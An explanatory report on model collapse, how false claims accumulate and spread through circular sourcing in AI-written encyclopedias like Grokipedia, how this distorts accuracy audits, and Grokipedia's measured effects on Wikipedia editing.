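In early model collapse, rare material disappears while the output still looks normal. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. An encyclopedia consists largely of rare facts about obscure people and places, so early collapse could damage it badly before readers noticed. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text in training data, describes a similar divergence between fluency and factual accuracy in language models.

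Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small language model from Meta, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. Each model then generated text to train the next one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, the quality fell only slightly.

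Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the most alarming experiments were unrealistic because each generation's data replaced all earlier data. In practice, people don't delete older web text when a new model comes out. The researchers compared replacing the data with accumulating it, where each generation adds to a pool that still contains the original human text.

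They worked out the mathematics for linear regression, a much simpler model than a chatbot. Let the error of the first model be 1. With replacement, each generation adds another 1, so the error after n generations is n. With accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/n of the pool, and the squared error it adds is only 1/n². The total after n generations is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

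| Generation | Error with replacement | Error with accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

They found the same pattern in experiments with small language models and with generators of images and molecules. Accumulating data stopped the errors from growing without limit, but it didn't make the AI-written data as good as human data.

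Later results are more pessimistic about how much AI text is safe. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a mathematical proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that the error stays below a ceiling, because the error can stop falling towards zero and still stay below that ceiling. The proof matters to developers who hope to improve a model by collecting more data, but it doesn't mean that 0.1% of AI text makes a model useless.

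*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises studies of image generators and language models in which a large enough share of human data prevented collapse. In practice, it is hard to know which data is human. According to *SynthSentry*, earlier studies established that collapse happens but gave developers no procedure for judging a collection of unlabelled text.

Developers can easily exclude Grokipedia itself from training data because it is all at one web address. Its text is much harder to find once people have copied it onto other sites. Even so, AI-written encyclopedias alone seem unlikely to cause model collapse as long as developers keep their older human-written text, which most have good reason to do.

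### How false claims spread without collapse

A false claim can spread even without model collapse. A model can write varied, fluent articles, keep almost all of its rare facts, and still repeat that someone won an award they never received.

Whether such errors build up depends on how quickly people or software remove them. Suppose each new edition of an encyclopedia adds errors to 1% of its claims and corrects a share c of the existing ones. Then

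new error share = old error share × (1 − c) + 1%

The error share stops changing when the corrections equal the additions, which happens at about 1%/c. Starting from an edition with no errors, the share develops like this:

| Edition | One in five errors corrected (c = 0.2) | Half of errors corrected (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 2.0% |
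| Final level | 5% | 2% |

A single value of c doesn't show that some errors are corrected more often than others. Suppose half of the new errors are obvious and half are plausible, and each edition corrects 50% of the obvious errors but only 5% of the plausible ones. After many editions, obvious errors level off at 1% of all claims (0.5%/0.5) and plausible ones at 10% (0.5%/0.05). About 91% of the remaining errors are then plausible ones, which readers are least likely to question.

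Circular sourcing, in which a claim appears confirmed because a second source copied it from the first, makes an error harder to correct. Wikipedia had this problem long before chatbots. In 2008, an American student invented the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to Wikipedia's article on the animal. As *The New Yorker* reported in 2014, news outlets repeated the name, and the article later cited one of them as evidence.

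A claim can also gain authority on its way into an AI-written encyclopedia. DiResta traces a false claim in the Grokipedia article about her to Mike Benz, a former State Department official. By her account, the writer Michael Shellenberger included it in 68 pages of written testimony to Congress, and Grok got it from that testimony. The testimony also discussed Hunter Biden's laptop, and Grok wrote that DiResta's team had been involved in Twitter's moderation of that story, a claim she says wasn't even in the testimony. Grok corrected the errors about two weeks after she reported them.

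An audit of source types would probably classify that testimony as a government document. It is good evidence of what a witness told Congress, but it doesn't independently confirm that what he said was true.

Circular sourcing is most direct when Grokipedia cites itself. These self-citations were still rare in September 2026, at about 0.1% of the Grokipedia citations in *Epistemic Substitution*, but the articles on Iran and Israel contained some. Circular sourcing can also happen less directly, if a chatbot cites Grokipedia, someone publishes the chatbot's answer, and Grok later uses that page as a source.

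### How circular sourcing distorts audits

Wikipedia is a weak standard for checking Grokipedia because comparing the two can't reveal errors that Grok copied from Wikipedia. As errors spread through circular sourcing, other sources also become less useful for checking, so an encyclopedia's measured accuracy can rise over time even if none of its articles improve.

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 claims, 600 are copied from Wikipedia and a model wrote the other 400. If 18 of the copied claims and 40 of the new ones are false, the real error rate is 5.8%. An auditor who uses Wikipedia as the answer key will miss the 18 copied errors and find at most the other 40, for a measured error rate of at most 4.0%.

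A year later, the auditor repeats the check using other websites as well. By then, ten of the model's 40 errors have spread to those sites, so the auditor finds pages that seem to confirm them. If Wikipedia's own 18 errors have spread too, the measured error rate falls to 3.0%, although all 58 false claims remain.

An LLM judge can cause the same problem. If its training data included a false claim from the encyclopedia, it may accept vague evidence for that claim more readily. Telling the judge to rely only on the evidence provided should reduce this effect, but it may not always comply.

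Several precautions help:

- Save dated copies of both encyclopedias and of every page used as evidence, so that others can see what each contained at the time.
- Prefer evidence published before the encyclopedia existed. For Grokipedia, that means before 27 October 2025. Evidence from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also avoids most AI-written text.
- Trace each claim to its earliest known appearance, and count independent origins instead of pages.
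- Where possible, use a judge whose training ended before the encyclopedia opened.

Suppose Grokipedia states that closing the Holmby shipyard put 300 people out of work, and an auditor finds the same figure on three websites. All three pages date from 2026, and none cites a source. They may all have copied Grokipedia, so the auditor should treat the claim as unconfirmed. The shipyard's payroll records from 1994 would settle it, because they predate Grokipedia.

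An auditor who applied the date limit to a 2026 election would mark every true statement about the result as unverifiable, because older evidence can't confirm it. For recent events, the best evidence is original documents, such as the official vote count. The auditor should report claims about these events separately.

### Effects on Wikipedia

English Wikipedia doesn't allow editors to use Grokipedia as a source, but a false claim from Grokipedia can still get in if a newspaper repeats it and an editor cites the newspaper. Wikipedia's wider ban on chatbot text, adopted in March 2026, can also keep out false claims if editors recognise the text.

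Only rough estimates exist of how much AI-written text Wikipedia already contains. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two AI-text detectors on English articles created in August 2024 and found that as many as 5% contained significant AI-written text. They had set the detectors to flag about 1% of older articles, which people had almost certainly written, so some of the 5% are false alarms. The detectors must also have missed some AI text.

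The formula for correcting an LLM judge's errors also works for AI-text detectors. When a detector with a 1% false alarm rate flags 5% of all articles, the real share of AI-written articles is about 4.5% if the detector catches 90% of them and about 8% if it catches only half. Detector quality is a serious concern, because on *WETBench*, a test that Bayer and Mitchsavl describe, detectors averaged 78% accuracy when trained on similar text and 58% without such training. The estimate also covers only new articles, not AI text that people add to old ones.

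Finding a bad article doesn't guarantee its removal. Wiki Education proposed deleting several Wikipedia articles because AI had invented their content. Any editor can cancel this kind of proposal, and other editors cancelled some of them. Wiki Education took the cancellations as a sign of how much Wikipedia's editors disagree about AI.

Grokipedia's launch may have had a more welcome effect. In *How AI Reshapes Human Content Creation*, the economists Leung and Strumpf (2025) studied about 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, roughly 170,000 of which had a Grokipedia counterpart at launch. They matched these with biographies that had no counterpart but were similar in earlier page views, editing history and other characteristics, then compared how activity changed in the two groups.

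This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose biographies with a Grokipedia entry went from 10 edits to 13 after the launch, while the matched ones went from 10 to 11. The estimated effect of Grokipedia would be 2 edits, since one of the three extra edits would probably have happened anyway.

Leung and Strumpf found that people edited and read Wikipedia biographies more when Grokipedia had an entry on the same person. The increase in editing was larger where Grokipedia's text differed more from Wikipedia's. One explanation is that people compared the two and found something to fix or add. Leung and Strumpf cite one Wikipedia edit as an example of a change inspired by information from Grokipedia.

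The study covers only 27 October to 16 November 2025, when curiosity about Grokipedia was highest. The site received more than two million visits on 28 October, and its traffic then declined. The groups may also have differed in ways that matching on past activity can't remove. Grokipedia's launch articles favoured popular and disputed subjects, and Grok rewrote disputed articles most heavily. If more of these subjects were in the news that November, their Wikipedia biographies would have attracted extra edits even without Grokipedia.

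More edits don't necessarily make an article more accurate. Editors may have corrected old mistakes or copied new ones from Grokipedia. To find out, researchers could check a random sample of the extra edits against evidence from before the launch.

Chatbots seem to draw readers away from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared popular articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers with articles that didn't, over the 12 months before and after the chatbot's release. Views fell more for the similar articles, and there was weaker evidence that editing fell too. Grokipedia attracts too few readers to take many away from Wikipedia. Law estimated that search engines sent Wikipedia about 1,600 times as much traffic as Grokipedia. Chatbots are a greater threat because someone who gets an answer from ChatGPT may never see the Wikipedia article behind it, and so can't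 correct a mistake there.
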